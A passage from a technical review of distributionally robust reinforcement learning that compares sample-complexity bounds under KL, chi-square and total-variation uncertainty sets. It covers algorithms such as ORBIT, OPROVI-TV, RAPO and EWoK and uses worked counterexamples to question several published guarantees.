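| H/λ | Largest possible KL factor | Nominal episodes per visit, for a state that the worst case visits once in 100 episodes |
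| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | at most 270 |
| 2 | 7.4 | at most 740 |
| 5 | 148 | at most 15,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | at most 2.2 million |
| 20 | 485 million | at most 49 billion |

When the adversary is weak, nominal data are nearly as good as worst-case data, but even an adversary with λ = H can have a noticeable effect. In the three-outcome example with λ = 10, the KL adversary more than doubles the probability of the worthless state, from 0.1 to 0.22. λ should reflect the changes that may occur at deployment, because raising it only to make learning easier produces a less robust policy.

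Chi-square has a similar limit. Its robust backup is the nominal mean minus the variance divided by 4λ, and ln(1 + x) is never more than x. If λ is at least H/2, the values again cancel along a path, leaving only a sum of variances, and the factor for a deterministic policy is at most

e^(H/(2λ) + H³/(96λ²)).

For H = λ = 100, this is about 4.7. Compounding the largest possible one-step factor, 1.5, over 100 steps would give about 4 × 10¹⁷. The first figure is much smaller because a policy's prospects cannot fall by a large amount at every step.

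These limits do not apply to the constrained problem, because a constrained adversary can use the full radius ρ at every step, however little is at stake. Under KL with ρ = 0.2, it can make a one-in-a-million event about 22,000 times as likely in a single step. ORBIT's guarantee for constrained KL therefore requires a lower limit on the positive transition probabilities as well as a moderate C_vr. This is a statistical reason to prefer the penalised version when there is a choice between the two.

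### Reweighting nominal episodes

The learner could also use importance sampling, which keeps the nominal episodes and weights each one by the factor for its path. The formulas above give this factor, up to errors in the estimated values.

The difficulty is the variance of the weights. A common rule of thumb is that N weighted episodes give estimates about as precise as N/E°[w²] unweighted episodes from the target model, where w is the weight. In the three-outcome example with λ = 5, E°[w²] for one step is 2.10 under KL and 1.11 under chi-square. If every step has the same outcomes, E°[w²] for a whole episode is the one-step value raised to the number of steps.

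| Steps | 10,000 nominal episodes are worth, under KL | Under chi-square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,800 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 240 | 5,900 |
| 10 | 6 | 3,500 |

Weighting each state by its ratio of visits, instead of weighting whole paths, would usually reduce the variance. But if many paths lead to the same state, the learner would have to estimate the ratio.

Weighting also adds no observations. If a million episodes contain ten records of a state, giving each record a weight of 18 still leaves the learner with ten observed outcomes. When the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, giving all the records of a state-action pair the same weight does not change the estimate for that pair. Weights can reduce approximation error when the function family F is too limited to fit every state well, because they make the regression fit better in the states that the worst-case model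 visits often.

### A different analysis for KL

Another way to avoid worst-case visits in the proof is to change the quantity whose errors it tracks. Let Z = e^(−V/λ). For a fixed policy under penalised KL, the robust Bellman equation becomes

Zₕ(s) = e^(−r/λ) · E°[Zₕ₊₁(s′)].

This equation is linear and averages with nominal probabilities. Errors in Z therefore propagate backward with nominal weights, as errors in V do under TV, and the factor e^(−r/λ) never enlarges them.

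The cost comes from converting between Z and V. An error of size x in a Q-value causes an error of at most x/λ in Z. Converting an error in Z at the start of the episode back into an error in V multiplies it by at most λ · e^(H/λ), provided that the estimates lie between 0 and H. With T now standing for the KL backup, the two halves of HyTQ's split together give

V(π*) − V(π_k) ≤ e^(H/λ) · { Σ E_π*[(T Qₕ₊₁ − Qₕ)₊] + Σ E_πk[(Qₕ − T Qₕ₊₁)₊] },

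where both averages are over visits in the nominal environment. This is the bound HyTQ uses for TV, multiplied by e^(H/λ). It fits the report by Panaganti and colleagues that their TV approach leads to an exponential dependence on the horizon, and it shows that what matters is H relative to λ.

This is only the first half of a proof. The rest would need HyTQ's other assumptions to hold for KL backups, including completeness of F, a finite transfer coefficient and the bilinear structure. If they hold, a log and online episodes from the nominal environment are enough. The factor e^(H/λ) in the error multiplies the number of samples by e^(2H/λ), which is 7.4 for λ = H and 22,000 for λ = H/5. The regression may require even more samples, because the targets in the general dual can also be exponentially large. A better proof might reduce the exponent, but Bahrami and colleagues' lower bound for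 offline learning suggests that it cannot remove the exponential growth.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* reports a much stronger result for the constrained problem, with regret bounds for KL and chi-square that need only interaction with the nominal model. The bounds include neither C_vr nor an exponential factor. They depend instead on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, which roughly counts how many policies in a row can each reveal a kind of Bellman error that the earlier ones did not.

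But the proof seems to have a gap. It shows that the overestimate of a policy's value equals the sum of its Bellman errors along visits under the worst-case model, then uses the same equation with visits under the nominal model without justifying the change. In the earlier example, the equation does not hold for nominal visits. If the learner overvalues the middle state by 1 and makes no other error, the average Bellman error over nominal visits is 0.1, but under KL the overestimate at the start is 0.163. That example uses a penalty, but a constrained KL adversary also makes low-value states more likely, so the same problem arises.

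A second reason for doubt is that the paper's comparison table lists a lower bound for constrained KL that grows as the smallest positive transition probability falls. The paper's upper bound does not depend on this probability, so it is below the lower bound when the probability is small enough. Neither objection affects the result for TV, where the paper assumes fail states and the change to nominal visits is valid.

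The experiments cover only TV. On a pole-balancing task with a maximum reward of 500, the robust agent, trained only in the nominal environment, stayed near 500 when the pole was between a quarter and twice its training length, while the best non-robust method got between about 330 and 480. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the robust backup, because the published pseudocode adds the dual term to the ordinary target instead of replacing that target with the robust one, and it trains the dual term towards zero.

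This December 2025 paper compares its results with those of only one hybrid robust algorithm, HyTQ. A hybrid guarantee for KL or chi-square that is polynomial in the horizon for every λ would therefore substantially improve on the methods the paper covers.

### Required by the proof or by the information

Under KL and chi-square, the worst-case model can reach only states that the nominal model can also reach. Nominal data can therefore, in principle, provide all the information the learner needs, and the requirement for worst-case samples comes from the proof. However, that information may take too long to appear in practice.

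If the worst-case model visits a set of states with total probability q, mistakes in those states can lower the robust value by at most about q · H. A learner that accepts a shortfall of ε can therefore ignore any set with q below ε/H. Under penalised KL, the nominal model visits a set with q = ε/H with probability at least (ε/H) · e^(−H/λ).

For H = 10, λ = 5 and ε = 1, this is 0.0135, so the learner's policy visits such a set at least once in 74 nominal episodes on average. The learner does not need worst-case samples here, even though the general hybrid proof would require them. For H = 100, λ = 5 and ε = 10, the lower limit is one visit in about 5 billion episodes. If the actual visit rate is close to this limit, the learner effectively lacks the information it needs, even with a better proof.

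Most states are far from the limit. Suppose a policy starts with a robust value of 90, has earned 45 halfway through the episode, and has reached a state worth 40. The total of 85 is only 5 below the starting value, so with λ = 5 the KL factor is e^(5/5) ≈ 2.7. The factor reaches the millions only on paths where the policy has lost most of its expected reward. Even then, the learner needs data about the state only if a different action could recover some of the loss. If no action can help, as with a broken machine, the learner only needs to know that the state is worthless.

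The hard case for nominal data is therefore a rare state in which the current policy does very badly but another policy would do well. A fallen robot that has not yet learned to stand up is an example. The designer can often identify such states in advance and, if the simulator allows it, start some training episodes in them. This provides the missing records without changing the transition model. Samples from the worst-case model become more attractive when nobody can identify these states in advance, or when the simulator cannot start in them.

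## When the nominal environment never shows the states that matter

Unlike a KL or chi-square adversary, a TV adversary can send the learner to states that never occur in training, if the uncertainty set allows it. Online episodes then contain no information about those states, so no algorithm can learn what to do there from such episodes alone. Lu and colleagues prove this with an example small enough to work through by hand.

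### A state that no episode visits

The example has a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives none. Each episode lasts three steps and starts in the good state. Under the nominal model, it stays there whatever the learner does. From the bad state, one action leads back to the good state with probability p, and the other with a smaller probability q. The two versions of the problem differ only in which action is better.

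Let p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, and let the TV adversary have radius ρ = 0.2. On each step, the adversary moves probability 0.2 from the good state to the bad one. On step 2, the good state is worth 1.8, and the bad state is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 with the better action and 0.1 with the worse one. The robust value at the start is therefore 1 + 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 2.58 if the learner chooses the better action in the bad state, and 2.46 if it chooses the worse one. The difference of 0.12 equals ρ(p − q).

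Yet every nominal episode spends all three steps in the good state and earns a total reward of 3. Even a million such episodes give the learner no information about the bad state. However it would act there, its expected shortfalls in the two versions add up to 0.12 per episode, so its expected shortfall in one of them is at least 0.06.

Regret is the total shortfall in robust value over all K episodes. A successful learner's regret grows more slowly than K, typically like √K, so its average shortfall goes to zero. Here the regret grows in proportion to K. In the July 2026 revision of their paper, Lu and colleagues state that every algorithm has regret of at least order ρ·H·K on at least one of two problems. The three-step example alone gives order ρ·K. The factor H comes from a construction with 3H steps, in which a wrong action can lose more reward.

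Every method needs the missing information, which is how the nominal model behaves after each action in the bad state. With a generative model, the learner could try one action ten times from the bad state and call it the better one if it led back to the good state at least seven times. This rule has about a 1% chance of being wrong. A log that covers the bad state would work just as well.

It doesn't help much if the nominal model can reach the bad state but does so very rarely. Lu and colleagues point out that if the good state led to the bad one with probability 2^(−H), the nominal model could reach every state, but the learner would still need exponentially many episodes. For H = 30, that probability is about one in a billion per step. An earlier paper by Dong and colleagues claimed regret of order √K for TV when every state can follow every other, but Lu and colleagues report essential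 errors in its proof, as do He and colleagues.

### Assumptions that restore learning under TV

The dual of the constrained TV problem contains the term ρ · (η − V_min)₊, where V_min is the lowest value of any state. In the two-state example, V_min at step 2 is 0.7, which the learner cannot learn from nominal samples.

If the learner knows that V_min is zero, the term becomes ρ · η, and only a nominal expectation remains. A fail state guarantees that V_min is zero, and HyTQ and RFQI both rely on one. Lu and colleagues use a weaker condition, vanishing minimal value, which requires that even the best policy has a robust value of zero in some state at the start of an episode. Since rewards are never negative, every policy then has zero value in that state, and some state has zero value at each later step too.

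Their example of the difference has two steps and two states. One state gives no reward and leads to the rewarding state with probability ρ. The learner sometimes escapes the first state in training, so it is not a fail state. But the adversary can remove exactly that probability, which makes the state's robust value zero. The condition excludes problems where the learner can still earn reward in the worst state, such as the two-state example with the bad state, or a robot that can get up after a fall.

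When V_min is zero, the worst-case value also has a second form:

(1 − ρ) × min Σ P(s′) · V(s′), over distributions P with P(s′) ≤ P°(s′)/(1 − ρ) for every s′.

The adversary sends probability ρ to a worthless state and distributes the rest so that no state's probability rises by a factor of more than 1/(1 − ρ). In the earlier example, with next states worth 10, 4 and 0 and ρ = 0.2, this factor is 1.25. The adversary raises the probabilities of the two lower states from 0.1 to 0.125 each, so the minimum expected value is 0.75 × 10 + 0.125 × 4 = 8. Multiplying by 1 − ρ = 0.8 gives 6.4, the value from the dual. The factors 1 − ρ and 1/(1 − ρ) cancel at every step, so errors in rare states never gain weight over a long episode.

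The assumption removes the need to know the right action in the bad state, but it does not help the learner discover that action. If we add a fail state to the two-state example, the adversary sends probability 0.2 there instead of to the bad state, and the start is worth 1 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.44 whatever the learner would do in the bad state. The regret disappears, but the robust objective no longer distinguishes between the two actions. If the deployed system ends up in the bad state, the learned policy may choose the worse one.

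Lu and colleagues note that adding an artificial fail state is harmless in ordinary reinforcement learning because no policy ever reaches it. In a robust problem, the fail state gives the adversary a new option, so a designer should add one only if a similar failure could happen at deployment.

Another option is to change the uncertainty set. Lu and colleagues use a set in which no transition probability can exceed a fixed multiple κ of its nominal value, which excludes any event that never happens in training. They obtain a guarantee by converting the problem into a TV problem with an artificial fail state, but the conversion requires a discount factor γ of at most 1/κ. This is because a state can become κ times as likely at every step, so discounting has to reduce the weight of later rewards at least as fast.

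This condition is restrictive in practice. With γ = 0.99, κ can be at most about 1.01. With κ = 1.25, γ can be at most 0.8, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a tenth of an immediate one. Without discounting, a factor of 1.25 per step compounds to about 70,000 over 50 steps, so bounding the ratio at each step does not by itself prevent support shift over a long episode.

### OPROVI-TV and an inventory problem

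OPROVI-TV is Lu and colleagues' algorithm for the constrained TV problem with vanishing minimal value. It needs no log and no generative model. Each episode has three stages:

1. Estimate the nominal transition probabilities from the counts so far.
2. Work backwards from the last step, using the dual without V_min, and compute an upper and a lower estimate of each robust Q-value. The margin around the estimates shrinks as the pair's count grows, and is wider where the value of the next state varies more.
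3. Run the policy that is greedy for the upper estimates in the training environment, and add the episode to the data.

The upper estimates encourage exploration because they make a pair with few records look better than it probably is. The lower estimates only tighten the margins.

To get within ε of the best robust policy, OPROVI-TV needs on the order of

min(H, 1/ρ) · H² · S · A / ε²

episodes, ignoring logarithms, for small enough ε. When ρ = 0, this is H³·S·A/ε², which matches the lower bound for ordinary online learning. For larger ρ, it has the same form as the best possible rate for a learner with a generative model in the discounted version of the problem. Under this assumption, then, the ability to sample any state on request brings no improvement in the rate.

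The factor 1/ρ appears because the adversary can send the learner to the worst state with probability ρ at every step. The advantage of being in a good state therefore lasts about 1/ρ steps on average, so values differ by at most 1/ρ. With H = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the bound is 20 times smaller than for the ordinary problem. But this comparison holds the absolute error ε fixed, while the largest possible value has fallen from 100 to 5. If the error must be the same fraction of the largest value in both problems, the robust learner's bound is 20 times larger.

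*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* tests OPROVI-TV on pole balancing. With ρ = 0.6 and large reductions in the strength of the push, the paper's neural-network method received two to four times as much reward as OPROVI-TV. Much of the gap may be because the state consists of four continuous numbers, so an algorithm that relies on counts has to group states together.

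Lu and colleagues apply OPROVI-TV to inventory control, which has a natural fail state. The state is the stock level, which is negative when customers are waiting for goods. In each period, a manager orders up to Q units, demand arrives, and the firm pays for ordering, storage and unmet demand. If the backlog exceeds a threshold B, the system enters an emergency state and stays there. The reward is 1 minus the cost as a fraction of its maximum. The emergency state always has the maximum cost, so its value is zero.

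Suppose the warehouse can hold I = 20 units and the backlog threshold is B = 10. With 5 units in stock, an order of 3 and a demand of 20, the stock level would fall to −12, so the firm would enter the emergency state. OPROVI-TV needs on the order of min(H, 1/ρ) · H² · (I + B) · Q / ε² episodes, regardless of the largest possible demand. For Q = 10, H = 50 and ρ = 0.1, that is 7.5 million divided by ε². No firm has records of that many 50-period episodes, so the learner would need a simulator built from past demand.

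The model is pessimistic in two ways. A real firm would usually recover from an emergency, perhaps by buying stock at a high price, but the model gives the firm no further reward after one. The uncertainty set also includes more than the shifts in demand that motivate it. If demand never exceeds 15, no change in its distribution can cause an emergency from a full warehouse, but a TV adversary over next states can move probability ρ directly to the emergency state. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this set is conservative, but it makes the simple dual valid from every stock level.

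### Measuring how much of the worst case the learner can see

Many problems lie between these extremes. They have no worthless state, but every state has some chance of appearing in training. For these, He and colleagues use C_vr, the largest ratio of a policy's worst-case visits to its nominal visits. In ordinary reinforcement learning, C_vr is 1. It is infinite in the two-state example, and at least about 210,000 in the variant with a transition probability of 2^(−H) when H = 20 and ρ = 0.2.

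Their online algorithm ORBIT has a guarantee for each of the three divergences, in both the constrained and the penalised problem. Besides the penalised KL and chi-square bounds from the previous section, these are the leading terms of its regret, ignoring logarithms:

| Adversary | Order of the regret over K episodes |
| --- | --- |
| TV, constrained | H² · √(C_vr · S³ · A · K) |
| TV, penalised | H² · S · √(C_vr · A · K) |
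| KL, constrained | (1 + H√S/(ρ·p₀)) · H · √(C_vr · S · A · K) |
| Chi-square, constrained | (1 + √ρ) · H² · √(C_vr · S³ · A · K) |

Here p₀ is a lower limit on every positive transition probability of the nominal model. None of the bounds requires a fail state, but a large C_vr can make them useless. In the workshop example where a good machine becomes worn once in a million days, C_vr is at least about 200,000. With three states, two actions and three days, the constrained TV bound does not fall below the largest possible regret, H·K, until after about 100 million episodes, even if we ignore its constants.

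He and colleagues also prove that some dependence on C_vr is unavoidable. For every learning algorithm, there is a problem on which its regret is at least of order √(C_vr · K). On the hardest problems, the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy must therefore grow in proportion to C_vr, as it does in ORBIT's bounds. The lower bound covers all three divergences and both versions of the problem.

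The hard instances for the constrained problem contain a critical state that is exponentially rare in training but has substantial probability in the worst case. With A actions, C_vr is 2^(2A) and the regret is at least of order 2^A · √K. For A = 10, C_vr is about a million and the average shortfall per episode is about 1,000/√K, so reducing the shortfall to 0.1 takes about 100 million episodes. Doubling the number of actions to 20 multiplies the number of episodes by about a million.

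A large C_vr does not always make a problem hard, because the ratio includes visits to fail states, where the learner has nothing to learn. In the inventory problem, a cautious policy may never cause an emergency in training, while the adversary causes one with probability ρ. C_vr is then infinite and ORBIT's bound guarantees nothing, but OPROVI-TV still has a guarantee. A more informative ratio for TV would leave out states known to be worthless.

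The experiments in the same paper are small. One problem has three steps, six states and ten actions, with a parameter β that sets C_vr = 3 + 1/β. For a fixed number of episodes, ORBIT's policy fell further below the best robust policy as C_vr rose. This matches the theory's prediction but does not test the exact rate. In another problem, with five states and five actions, every robust policy beat the non-robust one once the perturbation exceeded 0.6. In the third, Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes, and ORBIT did better than the non-robust algorithm in most of the changed environments.

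### Bounds that leave out the ratio

Two papers by the same three authors report guarantees for chi-square and KL that do not contain C_vr. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, study problems with finitely many states. Their algorithm, RVI-f, maintains upper and lower estimates of the robust value, much as OPROVI-TV does. They report that it needs the following numbers of samples, where p_min is the smallest positive nominal transition probability under the best robust policy:

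- chi-square: H⁵ · (1 + ρ) · S · A / ε²
- KL: H⁵ · e^(2H²) · S · A / (p_min · ε²)

They also give lower bounds, which match the chi-square result up to logarithmic factors and the KL result except for its dependence on H. They argue that chi-square and KL handle uncertainty "more smoothly" than TV, so rarely visited states do not cause the same trouble.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* relies instead on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension. To define it precisely, take the visit distributions of the learner's policies under the nominal model, and the robust Bellman errors of all candidate Q-functions. A new distribution μ is ε-independent of earlier ones μ₁, …, μₙ if some error function ξ has

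|E_μ[ξ]| > ε + √( E_μ₁[ξ]² + … + E_μₙ[ξ]² ).

The dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence in which each distribution is independent of those before it. It is of order S·A when there are finitely many states and actions. For chi-square, the paper reports a sample size of order H⁵ · (1 + √ρ)² · S² · A² / ε² and presents this as an improvement on ORBIT because it does not depend on C_vr.

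Neither chi-square bound can hold in general. Consider a corridor of n rooms. From each room, whatever the learner does, it moves to a lounge or to the next room with equal probability. Once in the lounge, it earns a reward of 1 on every remaining step. The corridor ends in a final room with two doors. One leads to the lounge, with time left to earn only a single reward of 1, and the other leads to a dead end with no reward. The learner does not know which door is which.

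A chi-square adversary with ρ = 1 can make "move on" certain in every room, because raising its probability from 1/2 to 1 and lowering the other to 0 gives a divergence of (1/2)²/(1/2) + (1/2)²/(1/2) = 1. This is the worst case, since moving on is always worse for the learner than entering the lounge. The adversary cannot change what lies behind the doors, because the chi-square constraint excludes transitions that never happen under the nominal model. The robust value is therefore 1 if the learner would choose the right door and 0 if it would choose the wrong one.

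In training, however, the learner reaches the final room with probability 2^(−n) in each episode. Until it does, it can only guess how the doors are arranged, so its expected shortfall is at least 1/2 in one of the two possible arrangements. With n = 100, it needs about 10³⁰ episodes to see the final room once. For a problem of this size (103 states, two actions and 102 steps) and ε = 0.1, the RVI-f bound is about 4 trillion episodes and the Bellman–Eluder bound is about 2 quadrillion, ignoring constants and logarithms. Constants cannot close the gap, because it grows without limit as the corridor gets longer.

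The same design works for any radius ρ, not only 1, if the nominal probability of moving on is 1/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 0.2 and 200 rooms, the learner would reach the final room about once in 7 quadrillion episodes.

The corridor also shows how much the gap in the Bellman–Eluder proof can matter. An optimistic learner that has never seen the final room can value both doors at 1. If it picks the wrong one, it overestimates its policy's robust value by 1. The worst-case model always leads to that door, so the average Bellman error under that model is also 1. The proof uses the nominal average, so it would bound the shortfall by 2^(−100) per episode when the true shortfall is 1.

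For chi-square, the bounds without C_vr contradict the lower bound of He and colleagues. In the corridor, C_vr is at least 2^n, and the number of episodes the learner needs grows at the same rate. The Bellman–Eluder paper's KL bound is proportional to ρ², so it wrongly implies that the learner needs almost no samples as the adversary becomes very weak. In that limit, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, which does need samples. The KL bound for RVI-f is consistent with the corridor, but only because e^(2H²) is so large (about 10⁸⁷ for H = 10).

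The dead end in the corridor is a fail state. Under TV, the adversary could send the learner straight there from any room, so the choice of door would matter little. Under chi-square, the adversary can only send the learner there through the final room. A fail state or a vanishing minimal value therefore restores learning only for TV.

A natural repair for the other divergences is to assume that C_vr is finite. The average absolute error under the worst-case model is then at most C_vr times the average under the nominal model, but the rest of the proof would have to control absolute errors instead of signed ones. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (September 2026) includes a coverage condition between the robust and nominal models. Any correct condition of this type must either exclude the corridor or give it an exponentially large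 coefficient.

Lu and colleagues do not need such a condition in their own multi-agent extension, a game against one opponent who can adapt between episodes. They keep the TV adversary and assume that, for every pair of policies, some state has zero robust value. If the opponent has B actions, the regret is of order min(H, 1/ρ) · H · S · √(A·B·K), with no coverage coefficient.

### What a log can add

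A log of episodes from the usual starting state misses the same states that online episodes miss. In the two-state example, even a billion logged episodes would contain no record of the bad state. A log can help only if some of its records begin elsewhere. For example, engineers may have reset a simulator to unusual states while testing it, or a firm may have taken over a warehouse that already had a large backlog.

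Very few such records can be enough. In the corridor, a single record from the final room reveals the right door. The learner would otherwise need about 2^n episodes to obtain that record. In the two-state example, if the log has 100 records of the better action in the bad state, the estimate of p = 0.9 has a standard error of 0.03. Since the adversary sends the learner to the bad state with probability 0.2 on the first step, this error changes the estimated robust value at the start by only about 0.006.

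Existing theory covers the case where the log alone is enough. For TV without a fail state, the offline algorithm P²MPO requires only that the log cover the best robust policy under every model in the set. The harder question is whether a log can supply only the states that training cannot reach while online episodes supply the rest.

It seems that adding a log to ORBIT should help, but this is an inference, since none of the guarantees discussed here covers the combination. HyTQ's theorem requires TV and a fail state, and ORBIT's results assume no log. ORBIT's exploration bonus depends on how often each state-action pair appears in the data, so a learner could start these counts from the log, provided that the logged transitions follow the nominal model. Well-covered pairs would then have small bonuses from the first episode, and a large visitation ratio would cause difficulty only in the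 remaining states. But the error in states that only the log covers would stop shrinking once the learner had used all the logged records, no matter how many online episodes followed.

It is especially important here to check that logged transitions follow the nominal model, because unusual states often arise under unusual conditions. If the workshop's only records of worn machines come from a month with a bad batch of oil, they may overstate how quickly a worn machine breaks. The records should also include more than one action in each unusual state.

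## Drawing samples from adversarial models, and what it costs

A learner that can change its simulator's transition rule can collect data on states that nominal training never reaches. How much sampling this takes depends first on whether the learner samples every model in the uncertainty set or only the one that is worst for its current policy.

### Every model or the current worst one

Suppose a robot simulator has adjustable mass, friction, motor strength and joint damping. A grid with 10 values for each of the 4 parameters contains 10⁴ = 10,000 models. At 10 episodes per model, one pass over the grid takes 100,000 episodes, and the learner has to repeat the pass whenever the policy changes much. The grid is also only a small part of a rectangular uncertainty set, in which the adversary can choose a different friction for every state and action.

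An adversary that responds to the current policy supplies one model at a time. This takes far less work, but the model changes with the policy. In the workshop, the worst case for an owner who always runs the machine is a breakdown risk of 0.3. If the owner switches to servicing it on day 1, every risk in the set gives the same total, so 0.3 is no worse than any other.

The learner also has to find the worst-case model, which depends on robust values the learner does not yet know. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) therefore defines a weaker kind of access. The learner supplies a policy and an estimate V of the values of later states, and the simulator draws each next state from the model in the set with the lowest Σ P(s′) · V(s′). If V is wrong, the samples still come from a model in the set, but perhaps not the worst one.

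### Changing parameters and training an adversary

Domain randomisation, the simplest method, draws new simulator parameters at random for each episode. On the grid above, a particular harmful combination would come up about once in 10,000 episodes. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, instead favour simulators in which the current policy does badly. Their algorithm, RAPO, gives simulator k a weight proportional to

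(prior weight of k) · e^(−β · score of k).

The score is the average estimated value of the next states that simulator k produces from recently visited states and actions. This is the KL adversary again, but it reweights simulators instead of next states. RAPO sets β so that the weights stay within a fixed KL divergence of the prior weights. If four equally likely simulators score 10, 9, 8 and 4, and β = 0.5, their weights become 0.04, 0.06, 0.11 and 0.79.

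Scoring takes little compute because it needs only one step per simulator from each sampled pair, although every simulator must be able to start from the same state. But the same value network is used to score every simulator, so the score reflects only the damage from one step under changed physics. A change that does a little harm at every step can look almost harmless. According to the pseudocode, RAPO also collects its episodes in the nominal environment and uses the altered simulators only for one-step targets, so it does not visit the states that several adverse steps in a row would reach.

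An older approach, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL; Pinto et al., 2017), trains the adversary as a second agent. The adversary disturbs the first agent during the task and earns reward when the first agent loses it. It can react to each state, so the designer does not need a grid. However, it needs its own training episodes, and the disturbed dynamics can exceed the chosen divergence from P° unless the designer limits the disturbances.

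Kim and Sreenath compared these methods on a simulated quadrotor that carries a load on a cable. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. In a harder test with a 0.5 kg load, a 1 m cable and stronger disturbances, RAPO's tracking error was 9.4 cm, compared with 14.6 cm for domain randomisation and 15.2 cm for RARL. RAPO never crashed, while domain randomisation crashed in 12% of episodes, RARL in 25% and an ordinary learner in 40%. These tracking errors exclude crashed episodes, which favours the methods that crashed most.

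The crash rates are less certain. The paper reports 20 test episodes, but 12% of 20 is not a whole number, so 20 may be the number per training run. If there were only 20 in all, seeing no crashes would be consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 14%.

### Resampling nominal next states

For KL, the learner can obtain worst-case samples without changing any parameters. The worst-case model multiplies each nominal probability by a factor proportional to e^(−V/λ). The learner can therefore draw a next state from the nominal simulator and accept it with probability

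e^(−(V(s′) − V_min)/λ),

where V_min is the lowest value among the possible next states. If it rejects the draw, it returns the simulator to the previous state and tries again. The table applies this to the three-outcome example with λ = 5.

| Value of next state | Nominal probability | Chance of acceptance | Share of accepted samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.135 | 0.428 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.449 | 0.177 |
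| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.395 |

The last column is exactly the KL worst case. The learner accepts 25.3% of draws, so each accepted sample takes about 4 draws on average. In general, this average equals the largest factor by which the adversary raises any probability. For chi-square, the same method would need an average of only 1.84 draws here.

The acceptance rate also gives the penalised robust value, V_min − λ ln(rate), which here is −5 ln 0.253 = 6.87. A learner that trains on the accepted samples with ordinary rewards gets 4.99, because it leaves out the adversary's penalty of 1.88. To solve the penalised problem, it has to add this penalty to the reward.

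Being able to reset the simulator makes a large difference. With importance weights, 10,000 nominal episodes of ten such steps are equivalent to only about 6 worst-case episodes. Resampling produces about 2,500 worst-case episodes from the same 100,000 simulated steps, because the learner rejects an outcome immediately instead of finishing an episode that will get almost no weight.

The method requires a good lower bound on the next states' values. If the three states were worth 60, 54 and 50 and the learner used zero as the bound, it would need about 87,000 draws per sample. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with an algorithm called EWoK, which draws N next states from the same state and action, then picks one with probability proportional to e^(−V/κ), where κ corresponds to λ. Any ordinary reinforcement learning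 algorithm can then learn from the selected transitions.

With finite N, however, this only approximates the worst case. In the example, EWoK would pick the worthless state with probability 0.16 for N = 2, 0.26 for N = 5 and 0.36 for N = 20, compared with the correct 0.395. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a small N also brought only a limited improvement, though a larger N did not always help. Their convergence proof also assumes a fixed radius, which requires κ to vary between states and actions, but the algorithm uses one κ everywhere.

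Many physics simulators are deterministic, so repeated draws would be identical. Wang and colleagues therefore added random noise to the state in Cartpole and to the actions in three walking and running tasks. The adversary can choose only among the outcomes of that noise, yet the policies were also robust to other changes. On Cartpole, EWoK did better than domain randomisation when the pole's length or mass changed, even though the domain-randomised agents had trained with changes to the parameter being tested. On the running task, EWoK got a lower reward than the ordinary learner in the nominal environment.

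Resampling next states from the nominal model is not enough for total variation (TV) uncertainty sets, because the worst state may never follow (s, a) in that model. In that case, the simulator must be able to jump to the worst state.

The learner may not need a simulator that can be reset if the disturbances are to the policy's inputs, such as sensor errors. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) estimates worst-case returns under such disturbances from trajectories already collected during ordinary training. This does not solve the problem for changed dynamics, because a sensor error changes the policy's choice of action but not the transition model.

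### Adversarial steps followed by a nominal one

A robust learner needs data from the states its policy visits under the worst-case model, but the dual form requires next states drawn from the nominal model. To get both, Gai and Shi's algorithm collects data for step h by running the first h − 1 steps in the approximate worst-case environment and only step h in the nominal one.

In the two-state example where nominal episodes never leave the good state, one adversarial step reaches the bad state with probability 0.2. The learner can then try an action in the bad state under the nominal model, and ten such tries take about 50 episodes.

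Their theorem covers TV and games with several agents, and it does not assume a fail state or a vanishing minimal value. With a single agent and finitely many states, its regret bound over T rounds is of order H² · S · A² · √T. Under the theorem's settings, each round takes about H · T² episodes, for a total of about H · T³. For the two-state example with ε = 0.1, the bound requires about 520,000 rounds and 4 × 10¹⁷ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result is therefore more useful as evidence that adversarial access makes learning possible than as a guide to how many samples to collect.

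### Experiments that start from a log

Le Pham Van, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Cross-domain Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner with a small log from the nominal environment and a simulator that does not match it. Their algorithm, HYDRO, leaves the simulator as it is and looks for transitions that could stand in for samples from the worst-case model:

1. Fit several transition models to the log.
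2. Run the policy in the simulator, and discard any transition whose state and action make the fitted models disagree too much.
3. For each remaining transition, use the fitted models and the TV dual to estimate the worst-case value of the next state.
4. Measure the gap between this estimate and the value of the next state that the simulator produced. Sample transitions with probability proportional to 1/(1 + gap).
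5. Apply RFQI's robust backup to the logged records and the ordinary backup to the simulator transitions with the smallest gaps.

In a deterministic environment with a fail state, a next state with value V has a worst-case value of (1 − ρ) · V. With ρ = 0.2, HYDRO therefore prioritizes simulator transitions whose next state has about 80% of the value the fitted models predict.

Matching values is less reliable when outcomes are random. In the three-outcome example with ρ = 0.2, the exact worst-case model gives the states worth 10, 4 and 0 probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The correct value is therefore 6.4, and the gaps between it and the states' values are 3.6, 2.4 and 6.4. Even if the simulator were this exact model, resampling its outputs in proportion to 1/(1 + gap) would raise the average to 7.1, because the state worth 0 has the largest gap and would be drawn less often.

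The experiments used 100,000 logged transitions, a tenth of a standard dataset, and simulators in which one or several parts of the robot's body differed. The table gives average returns over a range of changes in the test environment.

| Robot and change | RFQI, small log | HYDRO, one part differs | HYDRO, several parts differ | RFQI, full log |
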